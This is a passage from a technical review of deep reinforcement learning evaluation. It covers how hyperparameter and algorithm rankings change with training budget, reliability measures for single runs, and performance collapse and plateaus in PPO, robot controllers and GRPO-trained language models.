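The researchers consider the first two the most important to retune. The Adam result surprised them because the constant mainly prevents division by numbers close to zero, and designers rarely change it.

The result for steps of reward fits BBF's practice of shortening its learning targets after each reset. *Rainbow* (2017), which introduced the Rainbow agent, had already reported a milder version of the effect. Targets with three and five steps of reward both did well at first, but three steps did best by the end of training. *AutoRL Hyperparameter Landscapes* (2023) measured many settings at several points in training and also found that the relation between settings and performance changes over time, which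 is a problem for anyone who tunes an agent on only the early part of its lifetime.

The 2024 study has two weaknesses. The researchers tried more values at 100,000 steps than at 40 million frames and picked by hand which ones to run for longer, so they may have dropped some values that would have done best in long training. The THC scores are also hard to compare. They were higher across games than across budgets, which the researchers take as a sign that settings transfer worst between games. But the score depends on the widest gap in rank, and 26 games give more chances for a wide gap than two budgets do. If five values were ranked at random, the average score would be 0.4 across two budgets and nearly 1 across 26 games. Individual results still make the conclusion about games plausible. For the DrQ variant at 40 million frames, a batch size of 4 was best in Asterix, Breakout, Gopher and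 Seaquest, and worst in nearly all the other games.

### Korkmaz's theorem

These studies show that the ranking of settings can change as training gets longer. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, argues that the ranking of algorithms can change too, and that researchers have overlooked this. According to Korkmaz, the designers of methods for Atari 100k assumed that whatever was best at 200 million frames would also be best at 100,000 steps, so they compared their methods with complex agents such as Rainbow and left out simpler, older ones.

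The theorem behind the argument concerns tasks with episodes of H steps. The agent estimates the value of each action as a weighted sum of d numbers, called features, that describe the situation and the action. More features mean more weights to learn. The *inherent Bellman error*, I, measures how badly the best possible weighted sum can fit the learning targets, so a crude set of features has a high I. Zanette and colleagues proved in 2020 that an algorithm exists whose regret after K episodes, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, is

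regret(K) ≈ H d √K + H √d I K

They also proved that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, provided K is at least on the order of d². The first term is the shortfall from learning d weights from limited data, and its average per episode shrinks as K grows. The second is the shortfall from crude features, which grows in proportion to K, so the agent never makes it up.

Korkmaz compares a large set of d_α features with a smaller, cruder set of d_β = d_α^(1−ε/2) features, where ε is any positive number. With suitable values of I for each, the result has two halves:

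- When K is below d_α^(2+ε), an algorithm using the small set has regret of about H d_β √K on every problem in its class. On some problem in the large set's class, every algorithm has a regret of at least about H d_α √K.
- When K is above d_α^(2+4ε), the second term takes over. An algorithm using the large set has regret of about H d_α^(−2ε) K, while every algorithm using the small set has at least about H d_α^(−ε) K on some problem.

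The small, crude feature set does better when data are scarce, but the large, fine one overtakes it when data are plentiful. For example, if d_α = 100 and ε = 1, the small set has 10 features. Dividing the two formulas by H then gives 10√K + 0.01K for the small set and 100√K + 0.0001K for the large one.

| Episodes | Regret with 10 crude features | Regret with 100 fine features |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,100 | 10,000 |
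| 1 million | 20,000 | 100,100 |
| 100 million | 1.1 million | 1.01 million |
| 1 trillion | 10 billion | 200 million |

The lines cross at about 83 million episodes. Korkmaz also plots regret for several combinations of d and I, and their order below 1,000 episodes is the exact reverse of their order at 500,000.

The theorem's proof doesn't cover the shortest training budgets, where data are scarcest. The theorem states the first half for every K below d_α^(2+ε), which is 1 million in the example. But the proof relies on the lower bound of Zanette and colleagues, which holds only when K is at least about d_α², or 10,000 episodes. With fewer episodes, the formula for the large set gives a regret greater than K, which is more than the agent could lose at one point per step.

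The theorem also compares worst cases from two collections of specially constructed problems. Korkmaz treats the collections as descriptions of a single environment at two levels of detail, because all the problems share the same transitions. The theorem shows that the ranking can reverse for weighted sums of features, but it doesn't identify a single task on which this happens or establish how often it happens with neural networks on Atari games.

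A second argument is about *distributional* agents, which estimate the probabilities of different returns as well as the average. C51 does this with 51 fixed levels of return, while QR-DQN and IQN learn the levels. Korkmaz shows that if the true average values of two actions differ by a small gap g, an error of size g in one estimated distribution can be enough to reverse their order. Learning a distribution over k fixed levels to within g takes on the order of k/g² samples. With 51 levels and a gap of 0.1, that is about 5,100 samples, whereas estimating an average to the same precision takes on the order of 100. But such an error doesn't always reverse the order, because the agent chooses actions by their averages, and a histogram of 100 returns can be wrong in most of its bars while its average is nearly right. Distributional agents might therefore need far fewer samples than this argument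 suggests.

### The dueling network at 100,000 steps

Korkmaz's experiments are easier to relate to practice. The central agent is the *dueling network* from 2016, a version of DQN whose final layers split into two branches, one estimating how good the current situation is and the other how the available actions compare. Korkmaz trained it and six other DQN variants on Atari 100k, and also ran experiments at up to 200 million frames.

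The table puts Korkmaz's median scores at 100,000 steps next to published medians at 200 million frames. The 200-million-frame medians come from *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017), except IQN's, which comes from *Fully Parameterized Quantile Function for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

| Agent | Median at 100,000 steps | Mean at 100,000 steps | Median at 200 million frames |
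|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling | 0.230 | 0.292 | 1.51 |
| C51 | 0.094 | 0.311 | 1.78 |
| Double DQN | 0.092 | 0.317 | 1.18 |
| Prioritised replay | 0.084 | 0.279 | 1.24 |
| QR-DQN | 0.082 | 0.217 | 2.11 |
| IQN | 0.053 | 0.205 | 2.18 |
| DQN | 0.048 | 0.154 | 0.79 |

At the short budget, the dueling network's median is more than twice that of any other agent in the table. IQN has the best median at 200 million frames but ranks second to last at the short budget. Korkmaz finds that the distributional agents need orders of magnitude more steps to match the dueling network's scores.

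The dueling network also does well against methods designed for 100,000 steps. One of these, DrQ, adds altered screen images to the training of a dueling network. In its published results, DrQ beat DER by 82 per cent and OTR by 35 per cent, but the comparison didn't include a plain dueling network. Korkmaz's dueling network came within 11 per cent of DrQ's published score and scored 15 per cent higher than DrQ did when Agarwal and colleagues reran it. On these figures, most of DrQ's reported gain came from its choice of baselines, a problem Kielak had already identified with SimPLe.

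There are three reasons to be cautious about the size of the dueling network's lead. First, the lead depends on using the median, since by the mean the dueling network comes third, behind Double DQN and C51. Second, Korkmaz ran all the baselines with the hyperparameters from the DrQ paper. DrQ is itself a dueling network, so those settings may suit the dueling network better than the others, although the 2024 study found that good settings often transfer between similar agents at this budget. Third, the differences from DrQ are so small that detecting them reliably would take dozens of runs per game, going by Agarwal and colleagues' tests. Even with its lead over the other baselines, the dueling network isn't competitive today, since BBF's median on the same 26 games is about four times as high.

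### Does a long-budget score say anything about a short one?

Korkmaz concludes that an agent's performance in long training carries no relevant information about its performance when data are scarce. The seven agents in the table allow a rough test. When they are ranked by median, 10 of their 21 pairs have the same order at both budgets. Chance would give about the same number, which seems to support the claim.

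Six of the 10 pairs that keep their order involve DQN, which is last at both budgets, so every agent that beat DQN in long training also beat it in short training. Among the other six agents, 11 of the 15 pairs swap places. If that pattern were reliable, a strong long-budget score would be evidence of a weak short-budget score among close competitors, but seven agents are too few to establish this. The two sets of scores also come from different games (26 at the short budget and 55 or 57 at the long one) and different settings. The scoring rules differ too, because the long-budget scores are for each agent's best checkpoint.

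Rainbow is a better-controlled case, because its designers compared agents on one set of games throughout training. Rainbow reached DQN's final score after 7 million frames and finished with a much higher score. Removing either prioritised replay (which samples the most surprising stored steps more often) or multi-step targets hurt early performance, and removing multi-step targets also hurt final performance.

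Removing another component, the distributional part, had the effect Korkmaz would predict. *Rainbow* found that the agent without it did just as well as the full agent for the first 40 million frames and then fell behind. That is 100 times the Atari 100k budget of 400,000 frames, so an experimenter who stopped at the smaller budget would have concluded that this part did nothing.

Network size doesn't fit the theorem's pattern as neatly. If smaller function classes do better with little data, narrower networks should do better at 100,000 steps. But in the 2024 hyperparameter study, the narrowest image-processing layers were worst at 100,000 steps and best at 40 million frames. BBF's large network also does very well at 100,000 steps, though only with resets and other additions. The number of weights in a neural network is evidently a poor substitute for d in the formula.

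The evidence supports a weaker claim than Korkmaz's. A long-budget score is a reasonable guide to large differences, such as the one between DQN and Rainbow, but a poor guide to the order of agents that perform similarly. Researchers who design an agent for a short budget should therefore test the simple baselines at that budget instead of assuming that the best agent at a long budget is the strongest baseline.

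### What a single budget can show

A score at 100,000 steps shows how much an agent has learned by then, but not whether it is still improving.

Kielak's retuned Rainbow illustrates the problem. After 100,000 steps, its human-normalised score was 0.26 in Gopher and 0.03 in Q*bert, so it seemed to be learning Gopher much better. After 500,000 steps, its score was 0.24 in Gopher and 0.62 in Q*bert. Much higher scores were possible in Gopher. Standard Rainbow, which updates its network much less often, averaged 3,650 points there after 2 million steps, compared with 749 for the retuned agent after 500,000. The retuned agent might have started improving again in Gopher with more training, but Kielak stopped at 500,000 steps because of the computation required.

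The choice of games adds to the problem. Kaiser and colleagues chose the 26 games in Atari 100k because SimPLe or Rainbow had scored better than random play on them within 100,000 steps. This rule leaves out games on which both agents start slowly, so the benchmark can't reward an agent that starts slowly but keeps improving. Schwarzer and colleagues partly addressed this by testing BBF on 29 more games, but with the same short budget.

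A score at a single budget, even a long one, can't show whether an agent is still improving. Scores at two or more budgets can, provided the agent and its settings stay the same. If the designer retunes the agent for each budget, as happened with Rainbow and DER, the scores belong to different agents and don't form a learning curve.

The main obstacle to these comparisons is running time. In the 2024 hyperparameter study, a run took two to four hours at 100,000 steps and one to two days at 40 million frames, which is only a fifth of the standard long budget.

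## Stability within single runs

Scores at two training budgets can show that an agent got worse, but not whether it declined slowly or suddenly. To find out, researchers need to test single runs frequently and have a way to summarise the drops in score.

Some change in an agent's policy during training is normal. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues) found that when DQN plays Atari, the action it rates highest changes in a large fraction of situations within a few network updates. Most of these changes do little harm, but some do a lot. In *Stabilizing Deep Reinforcement Learning with Conservative Updates*, Tessler, Merlis and Mannor (2019) trained TD3, a method for controlling simulated robots, for five runs of 1 million steps per task. On a pole-balancing task it reached the maximum score of 1,000, yet a near-perfect policy could be very bad at the next test.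 They plotted each run without the usual moving average, which would have hidden these drops.

They also tested the agent on 100 episodes every 1,000 training steps, so unlucky tests can't explain much of the variation. A balancing episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so testing one run could take 100 million steps, 100 times as many as training it, which is practical only in a simulator.

### Measuring reliability

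Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, proposed a standard set of measures for how scores vary over time within a run, between runs, and between repeated episodes of a fixed policy. For each kind of variation, they measured both the spread and the worst cases.

| Where scores vary | Spread | Worst cases |
|---|---|---|
| Over time within a run | Interquartile range of the changes between tests | Average of the worst changes between tests, and of the worst drawdowns |
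| Between runs | Interquartile range of scores at the same point in training | Average final score of the worst runs |
| Between episodes of a frozen policy | Interquartile range of returns | Average return of the worst episodes |

The *interquartile range* is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles, so it ignores extreme values. For the extremes, Chan and colleagues borrow *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) from finance:

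CVaR at level α = average of the lowest fraction α of the values

Suppose a robot vacuum with a frozen policy earns a return of 60 on nine trips out of ten and −10 on the tenth, when it strands itself. The interquartile range of its returns is 0, which suggests perfect reliability, but the CVaR at 10 per cent (the mean of the worst 10 per cent of returns) is −10.

**Detrending.** Measuring spread over time is harder because a good agent's scores should change. Agent B's scores rise steadily from 0 to 100 and have an interquartile range of 50, while agent A's stay at 60 for most of training and have an interquartile range of 0. Chan and colleagues therefore subtract the previous score from each score and measure the spread of these changes within a sliding window. B's changes are all +10, so its spread falls to 0. But agent C loses 10 points in each of its last three intervals, so its spread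 over that stretch is also 0. Detrended spread shows erratic progress but doesn't show a steady decline, which is why the worst-case measures matter.

**Step-to-step drops.** The short-term risk measure is the CVaR of the change in score per unit of training:

change = (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁) / (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁)

Agent C's changes, in points per million steps, are +30, +30, +20, +10, 0, −20, −20, −10, −10 and −10. The worst 20 per cent are the two values of −20, so the CVaR is −20. It is 0 for A and +10 for B, which improves even in its worst interval.

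**Drawdown.** The long-term risk measure is the CVaR of the drawdown, which is the gap to the best score so far, written here as a negative number. At C's ten tests after the start, the drawdowns are 0 five times and then −20, −40, −50, −60 and −70. C's drawdown figure is the average of the worst two, −65. An agent that alternated between 80 and 60 would have the same step-to-step figure as C, −20, but its drawdown figure would be only −20. Using both measures distinguishes an agent that wobbles from one that keeps falling.

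Larger scores usually come with larger swings, so Chan and colleagues divide these figures by the range of performance, from the starting score to the 95th percentile. C's range is 90, so its normalised drawdown figure is −0.72.

Drawdown depends on how often the experimenter tests the agent, because more tests mean more chances of a lucky high score that inflates it. Comparisons therefore need the same testing interval.

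They say that for their other measures, the testing frequency only affects how noisy the estimates are. That seems too optimistic for the step-to-step measure. If agent A's test scores on its plateau had random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two successive tests would have a standard deviation of about 7. The measure would then be 7 points per million steps with a test every million steps, and 14 with a test every half million, although the policy is the same. Holding the interval constant is safer for both measures.

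### Reliability and median scores

Chan and colleagues applied the measures to five methods for controlling simulated robots, with 30 runs of 2 million steps on each task. During training, SAC and TD3 had the best median performance and were about equal, but SAC was better on every reliability measure. Both did relatively poorly on the measures for frozen policies, despite their high medians.

They also re-analysed existing runs of four DQN-style agents on 60 Atari games, with five runs of 200 million frames per game. Rainbow had a significantly better median than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures, sometimes significantly.

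The robot results depend partly on tuning. An automatic search set the hyperparameters for each task to maximise final performance. The same methods might rank differently if they were tuned for stability.

Researchers still use these measures, though selectively. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained agents to defend simulated computer networks, with 25 runs per condition. They report the spread over time, the spread between runs and the worst cases over 1,000 episodes of each final policy, but neither measure of drops within a run.

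In one study, training was far steadier with sparse rewards, which the agent gets only in a few key situations, than with dense rewards, which it gets all the time. But one sparse reward, a penalty given only when every computer was compromised, produced steady training and poor agents, so a stability score should be reported with a performance score.

Scale may explain part of the gap between the two kinds of reward. A dense reward could subtract 50 points per step on a network of 50 computers, while a sparse one could subtract at most 1. Bates and colleagues' formula for spread over time uses raw rewards, without dividing by the range of performance.

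Other recent papers define their own measures of decline, such as Xie and Liu's drop, so their results are hard to compare.

### Collapse in PPO

In 2023 Shibhansh Dohare, Qingfeng Lan and Rupam Mahmood showed that PPO's performance can collapse when training goes on for longer than usual, even though PPO limits how far each update can move the policy. *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reproduced the effect on several simulated robot tasks, with 30 runs per task. PPO's average score rose and then gradually fell, and the gap between successive policies widened over training. Keeping the network's weights within a fixed range prevented the decline and kept successive policies close together. The plots cover only tasks on which PPO collapsed, so they don't show how common collapse is.

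Dohare and colleagues blamed Adam, the optimiser that sets the size of each weight change. For each weight, leaving out minor corrections, Adam computes

change = learning rate × (running average of the gradient) / √(running average of the squared gradient)

With Adam's usual settings, the average in the numerator adapts over about 10 updates and the one in the denominator over about 1,000. Suppose a weight's gradient has long been 1 and jumps to 10 when the agent reaches an unfamiliar part of the task. After 17 updates, the numerator is about 8.5, but the square root of the average in the denominator is only 1.6, so the weight changes about five times as fast as usual. This can happen even if both gradients are tiny, because only their ratio matters. If both averages adapt at the same rate, the fraction can never exceed 1, so Dohare and colleagues recommended matching the rates.

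The remedy doesn't always work. In *Self-Driving Car Racing* (2024), PPO reached an average score of 800 in a driving game within 400,000 steps but suddenly became unstable after about 600,000. With matched rates, it passed 700 in under 100,000 steps but then quickly collapsed.

**Dead neurons.** In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause inside the network. They trained PPO on six Atari games and four simulated robot tasks, with five runs per setting and a constant learning rate. They varied the number of passes PPO makes over each batch of experience.

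Performance collapsed in three of the six games and three of the four robot tasks. More passes made performance collapse earlier, but it collapsed with any number of passes if training lasted long enough. Shorter training runs would therefore have made the same settings look stable.

They measured the *feature rank*, roughly the number of independent patterns in the network's last hidden layer. A network with a high rank can distinguish many situations. The rank fell in five of the six games, and where it collapsed, performance collapsed too. At that point nearly all the layer's neurons were *dead*, meaning they output zero whatever the screen showed. The policy then chose actions with almost the same, nearly uniform probabilities in every situation.

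PPO's limit failed because it applies to each situation separately. It stops rewarding a change in one situation once that situation's action probability has moved far enough, but it ignores side effects on other situations. Suppose only one neuron is still alive, with an output of 1 in situation X and 3 in situation Y, and the policy chooses between two actions with equal probability in both. Training makes the first action more likely in both situations, and PPO's limit is a 20 per cent increase. Y reaches the limit first, at a probability of 0.6, and stops contributing to the updates. X keeps contributing until its own probability reaches 0.6. Because both situations depend on the same neuron, the probability in Y has by then reached 0.77, an increase of 54 per cent.

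In Moalla and colleagues' runs, the probabilities went furthest beyond the limits around the time the rank collapsed, and the agents didn't recover. Around the collapse, copies of the network also got sharply worse at learning an unrelated task in a fixed amount of training.

Setting Adam's two decay rates equal, or resetting its averages for each new batch, raised the feature rank on Atari but didn't prevent collapse. Penalising changes in the last hidden layer worked better, and eliminated collapse in NameThisGame and Phoenix, where it had been severe. The networks were small and lacked the normalisation layers that many newer agents use, so these results may not apply to those agents.

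Adam's large steps and dead neurons could both contribute to a collapse, and neither account explains every case.

### Five robots that unlearned

Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025), in *NFQ2.0*, modernised an early relative of DQN and trained it to swing up and balance a pole on a physical motorised cart. They did five runs of 500 episodes of up to 400 steps, and tested the policy once after every training episode.

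All five runs found a good policy within 120 episodes, about 40 minutes of practice. From about episode 200, their policies got noticeably worse. Most let the pole fall, let it tilt too far or drove the cart away from the centre of the track, and none had recovered by episode 500.

The curves also showed a milder decline between episodes 120 and 200, which the researchers traced to the test procedure. Each test started from wherever training had left the pole. Network updates took longer as stored experience accumulated, so the pole had more time to stop swinging and later tests started from harder positions. Some brief spikes of very bad performance after episode 200 came from tests that started near the end of the track. These checks helped the researchers distinguish test artefacts from real unlearning.

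Performance did decline later in training, but Lange and colleagues left the cause for future work. They compare the decline to overfitting. Bad data doesn't seem to be the cause, because a fresh network trained on all 500 episodes from one run, with a tenth of the learning rate, did at least as well as the best policy from live learning. When they trained three fresh networks on an earlier part of the data, two got worse if training went on too long. They stopped their later experiments at 200 episodes.

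### Collapse in language models

Reinforcement learning is also a standard way to train language models to reason. In a typical set-up, the model writes several answers to a maths problem and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if not. GRPO, a relative of PPO, compares answers to the same problem and makes the better ones more likely.

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation*, trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model Qwen3-1.7B on grade-school maths with GRPO and five other methods, which add guidance from a *teacher*. The teacher is typically a copy of the model that has seen the correct answer and can judge each word. Training lasted 500 steps, each one update of the model. They counted a run as collapsed when its average reward stayed below 0.05 for ten steps in a row.

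| Method | Average reward, steps 1–100 | Steps 301–400 | Steps 401–500 | First collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDPO | 0.306 | 0.000 | 0.000 | Step 50 |
| GRPO plus teacher, fixed mix | 0.859 | 0.006 | 0.001 | Step 221 |
| GRPO plus teacher, automatically balanced | 0.877 | 0.464 | 0.000 | Step 358 |
| RLSD | 0.855 | 0.259 | 0.005 | Step 362 |
| GRPO alone | 0.840 | 0.802 | 0.075 | Step 412 |
| M3-Select (their method) | 0.846 | 0.846 | 0.810 | None |

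GRPO alone would have looked stable in an experiment that stopped at 400 steps, because its reward had barely changed from its early level.

GRPO's comparison within groups helps explain why a collapsed run doesn't recover. If all eight answers to a problem are wrong, they get the same reward, so the model can't learn from it. The model can learn from the reward again only when it happens to write a correct answer. For methods that combine the reward with a teacher's signal, Jiang and colleagues trace the start of the collapse to the reward's effect on the weights, which is thousands of times stronger than the teacher's. Their own methods put the two signals on a common scale and limit the teacher's influence where it conflicts with the reward.

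These results have several limitations:

- The collapse criterion tracks reward on the answers that the model produces during training, not accuracy on problems held back for testing.
- The threshold catches only near-total failure. On a 100-point scale it would be 5 points, so agent C, which falls from 90 to 20, would not count as collapsed.
- The table gives one collapse time per method, so it doesn't show how much the timing varies between runs. With a different model, Llama-3.2-1B, two of three runs of the authors' other method, M3-Soft, also collapsed. Two further runs with a lower learning rate survived.
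- Collapse depends on the task. With the same settings, GRPO alone collapsed on harder maths problems but kept an average reward of 0.90 on simple word problems.

### What averaging over runs hides

The maths results come from individual training curves, but most papers on games and robots plot an average across runs. Suppose five runs each reach a score of 90 after 2 million steps and later drop to 0 between two tests, the first at 3 million steps and the others at 4, 5, 6 and 7 million.

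| Steps (millions) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs still working | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Average score | 90 | 72 | 54 | 36 | 18 | 0 |

The average falls by 18 points per million steps, although every run lost all 90 points at once. Five agents that slowly forgot the task would produce the same average. The two groups need different remedies, because an operator could catch a slow decline early but would get no warning of a sudden one.

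The gradual decline in *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* is an average over 30 runs, so it doesn't show whether single agents declined gradually. Averages can also hide a collapse completely. If one run in 20 drops from 90 to 0 while each of the others gains 5 points, the average still rises slightly.

A shaded band from the lowest to the highest run shows that some run did badly, but not whether it was the same run throughout or different runs at different times. Chan and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating drops and drawdowns run by run. Plotting some single runs also helps. Moalla and colleagues did this for NameThisGame, which let them match each run's collapse to the moment when PPO's limits failed.

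### Keeping the best checkpoint

As with agent C, a later collapse matters little if the experimenter keeps the best checkpoint and uses it without further training. Lange and colleagues' cart needs only one good controller, and every run produced one before its performance declined.

Finding the best checkpoint takes work, however. In one of their runs, the policy after 74 episodes had the lowest cost in its single test. They then gave several promising policies five longer tests each. The policy after 134 episodes balanced better than the one after 74, with an average tilt of 1.24 degrees compared with 1.68. The policy after 105 episodes, which had looked fine in its single test, dropped the pole in several of the longer ones. Testing after every episode also doubled the time on the machine. Jiang and colleagues' accuracy table has a related problem, because they chose checkpoints by the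 same test accuracy they report. One entry for SDPO comes from step 20, before that run collapsed.

If an agent that must learn while in use returns to an old policy, it loses what it has learned since. That policy may also no longer be the best one if the environment has changed.

Two approaches try to keep the protection that a checkpoint gives while letting the agent continue to learn. Tessler and colleagues separate the policy that acts from the one that learns. At intervals they play ten episodes with each and replace the acting policy only if the learning policy does better according to a statistical test. This reduced the swings within runs on simulated robots and improved stability on most tasks. But on the pole-balancing task, the agent makes a comparison after every 10,000 steps of training, and each comparison can take up to 20,000 steps. The method also needs a task that it can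 restart, so that both policies face similar conditions.

In *Long-MDR*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter language model to answer research questions with up to 75 tool uses, such as web searches. During training, the model's choices sometimes narrowed sharply while its reward stopped rising. When both happened, they restored the last checkpoint from before the narrowing, lowered the learning rate, strengthened the incentive to explore, and resumed training. Validation scores kept rising after they resumed the main run from step 20, but the number of tool uses allowed was also growing, so the intervention may not explain all of the improvement.

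An agent restored from a checkpoint may soon collapse again if it resumes training with the same settings. Moalla and colleagues found that PPO's networks deteriorate throughout training, well before the score falls, so the checkpoint with the highest score can already be close to failing.

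## Very long runs on an unchanging task

An agent can avoid collapse and still plateau well below the best achievable score. Long runs used to be too slow for anyone to study this closely, but GPU simulators now make billions of environment steps practical. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) trained agents for up to a trillion steps, 20,000 times the standard number for Atari.

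### Why learning curves go flat

A common explanation for plateaus is too little exploration. If an agent settles early on nearly the same action each time it meets a given situation, it stops finding better ones. But agents also plateau on tasks with frequent rewards, where exploration isn't especially hard.

Another explanation is *loss of plasticity*, a network's declining ability to learn new things after long training. Maheshwari and colleagues say a network has lost plasticity if it can't improve as effectively as a freshly initialised one. They say the precise cause of this loss is still unknown.

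Beukman and colleagues investigate a different possibility, that each update moves the policy too far given how noisy the data are. The policy would then keep changing without getting better.

These explanations can overlap. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied PPO on tasks where an action is a number, such as the force on a robot's joint. The network outputs an average action, and the agent explores by adding random noise with standard deviation σ, which often shrinks during training. For an action at distance d from the average, the gradient that moves the average is proportional to d/σ². Since d is usually about as large as σ, the gradient grows like 1/σ, and the curvature of the training objective grows like 1/σ². When σ falls from 1 to 0.1, gradients become about 10 times larger and the curvature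 about 100 times larger.

Plain gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the curvature, so a rate that was safe early in training can be far too high later if the curvature rises. Researchers have also linked large gradients and high curvature to loss of plasticity, and Grieco and colleagues argue that shrinking exploration noise is one of the main contributors to that loss in this setting. They prove how fast gradients and curvature grow under conditions they consider mild, but only for policies with this kind of noise. They conclude that smaller steps should reduce the late collapse of PPO but not prevent it, because they don't stop the curvature from rising.

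### A plateau in noisy gradient descent

Beukman and colleagues illustrate their explanation with a problem that has no agent in it. The task is to find the point x in 50 dimensions with the smallest squared length, so the answer is the origin. Each update moves x against the gradient, which is 2x, but the program sees the gradient only with random noise added. The noise has a variance of 9/50 in each dimension, or 9 in total. With step size s, one update is

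new x = x − s(2x + noise) = (1 − 2s)x − s × noise

The noise averages zero and doesn't depend on x. If D is the expected squared distance from the origin, it therefore changes according to

new D = (1 − 2s)² D + 9s²

The first term shrinks the distance and the second adds some back. Far from the origin the shrinking dominates. Close to it the two effects balance, and D stops changing when

D = 9s² / (1 − (1 − 2s)²) = 9s / (4(1 − s))

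For s = 0.1 this gives D = 0.25, a typical distance of 0.5 from the answer. For s = 0.01 it gives D = 0.023, a typical distance of 0.15. The table shows both step sizes from a starting distance of 10.

| Number of updates | 10 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical distance with s = 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Typical distance with s = 0.01 | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

An experimenter who stopped after 100 updates would prefer the larger step size, and one who stopped after 200 would prefer the smaller. On its plateau, the run with the larger step size still moves x by about 0.32 per update, but around the origin instead of towards it.

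Another remedy is to keep the step size and average N noisy gradients before each update, which divides the 9 in the formula by N. With N = 11 and s = 0.1, the distance settles at 0.15, the same as with s = 0.01 and no averaging. The two remedies need about the same amount of data here, because halving the distance takes 3 updates of 11 gradients each with averaging and 34 updates of one gradient each with the smaller step size. The advantage of averaging is that a program can collect the 11 gradients at the same time.

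### PPO's outer and inner loops

Beukman and colleagues apply this picture to PPO, whose training has two loops. In the *outer loop*, the current policy collects a batch of experience from many copies of the environment at once. In the *inner loop*, PPO makes several passes over that batch in small portions, called *minibatches*, and updates the network's weights once per minibatch. They ignore the details of the inner loop and treat each round of the outer loop as one step of noisy gradient descent. The step size is how far the policy moves in a round, and the noise is the difference between the return estimated from the batch and the true return.

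PPO limits how far the policy moves by comparing it with a reference policy, normally the one that collected the batch. One experiment varied this limit without changing the data by using a version of PPO whose reference is a running average of recent weights. An older reference holds the policy back more, so each step is smaller. In ordinary PPO with 256 minibatches and 8 passes, the reference is on average 1,024 updates old.

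Agents were trained to move 512 differently shaped two-dimensional robots to a target, with five runs per setting, and scored on the share of robots that reached it. With a reference only a few updates old, agents learned quickly and then plateaued, though their policies kept changing a lot from round to round, like x in the toy problem. With a very old reference, learning was too slow to finish within the budget.

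These curves alone don't rule out the other explanations, because the networks of the agents on the plateau might also be damaged. So Beukman and colleagues continued training agents from checkpoints on the plateau with an older reference, which made the steps smaller. The agents immediately started improving again and eventually performed as well as agents that had used the older reference throughout. When the researchers made the steps larger for a well-performing agent, its performance fell to the lower plateau.

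The agents that resumed learning had the same weights as before, so their networks could still learn, and the experience they were collecting was good enough to learn from. This is strong evidence that neither the networks nor the experience caused the plateau. The noisy-descent formula predicts both results. On the plateau, cutting s from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the distance from 0.5 to about 0.16 in 100 updates, and raising s again returns the distance to 0.5 in about ten updates.

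With a reference 8 updates old, agents did significantly worse than well-tuned ones at every Adam learning rate tried, so adjusting the inner loop's learning rate wasn't enough. When the reference was recent, extra passes over each batch also made plateaus more likely. Larger batches made plateaus less likely and let agents take larger steps without getting stuck. However, that comparison counted policy updates, so agents with larger batches saw more data.

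**The data-to-divergence ratio.** Beukman and colleagues combine the amount of data and the size of the step into one number:

data-to-divergence ratio = environment steps in the batch / KL divergence between the new policy and the one that collected the batch

A batch of 500,000 steps that moves the policy by a KL divergence of 0.01 has a ratio of batch size to divergence of 50 million. Doubling the batch or halving the divergence doubles the ratio. Agents with a low ratio plateaued early and gained little from more training. Agents with a high ratio learned slowly and used up their training budget before reaching their ceiling. The best ratio rose with the budget, so this is another setting that experimenters can't tune on a short run and reuse on a long one.

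### A trillion steps in Kinetix

More parallel environments raise the ratio in two ways. Each batch contains more data, and PPO makes more updates before replacing its reference policy. The researchers recommend keeping the learning rate and minibatch size fixed and making more minibatches. They tested this on published code for training simulated robot hands and arms, which had raised the minibatch size from 16,384 to 98,304 steps when it used more environments. Going back to 16,384 greatly improved PPO over 10 billion steps and narrowed its gap to the newer method the code was meant to demonstrate.

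Their largest test used Kinetix, a benchmark of randomly generated two-dimensional physics puzzles in three sizes. The training program favours puzzles the agent solves about half the time, so the mix changes as the agent improves. The score comes from a fixed set of puzzles sampled from the full range, so the measured task doesn't change.

With the existing set-up of 2,048 parallel environments, performance went flat before ten billion steps and then declined. With 1,048,576 environments spread over 128 GPUs, performance kept rising up to a trillion steps and ended much higher. The added environments helped most on the largest puzzles, while about 65,000 seemed sufficient on the smallest. Each setting had three runs. Results on a separate set of puzzles designed by people were noisier but followed roughly the same trend.

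The improvement required a great deal of experience early on. Each environment contributes 256 steps to a batch, so the large run collects about 268 million steps before its first policy update. In its first ten billion steps it completes only about 37 rounds of updates, compared with about 19,000 for the original set-up. The whole trillion-step run has about 3,700 rounds. These settings would work badly for an experimenter with a small budget or for a physical robot. A program could collect a full batch from fewer environments, but that would take far longer.

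Several results support the explanation that the steps were too large. Using 8,192 environments and an older reference policy delayed the plateau. Examining more candidate puzzles, which the large run also did, didn't prevent it. Cutting the learning rate to a fifth avoided the early plateau, but training was then too slow to reach very long budgets. This last result is hard to reconcile with the robot experiments, where no learning rate made up for an unsuitable reference policy. A sufficiently small learning rate may also keep the whole round of updates small.

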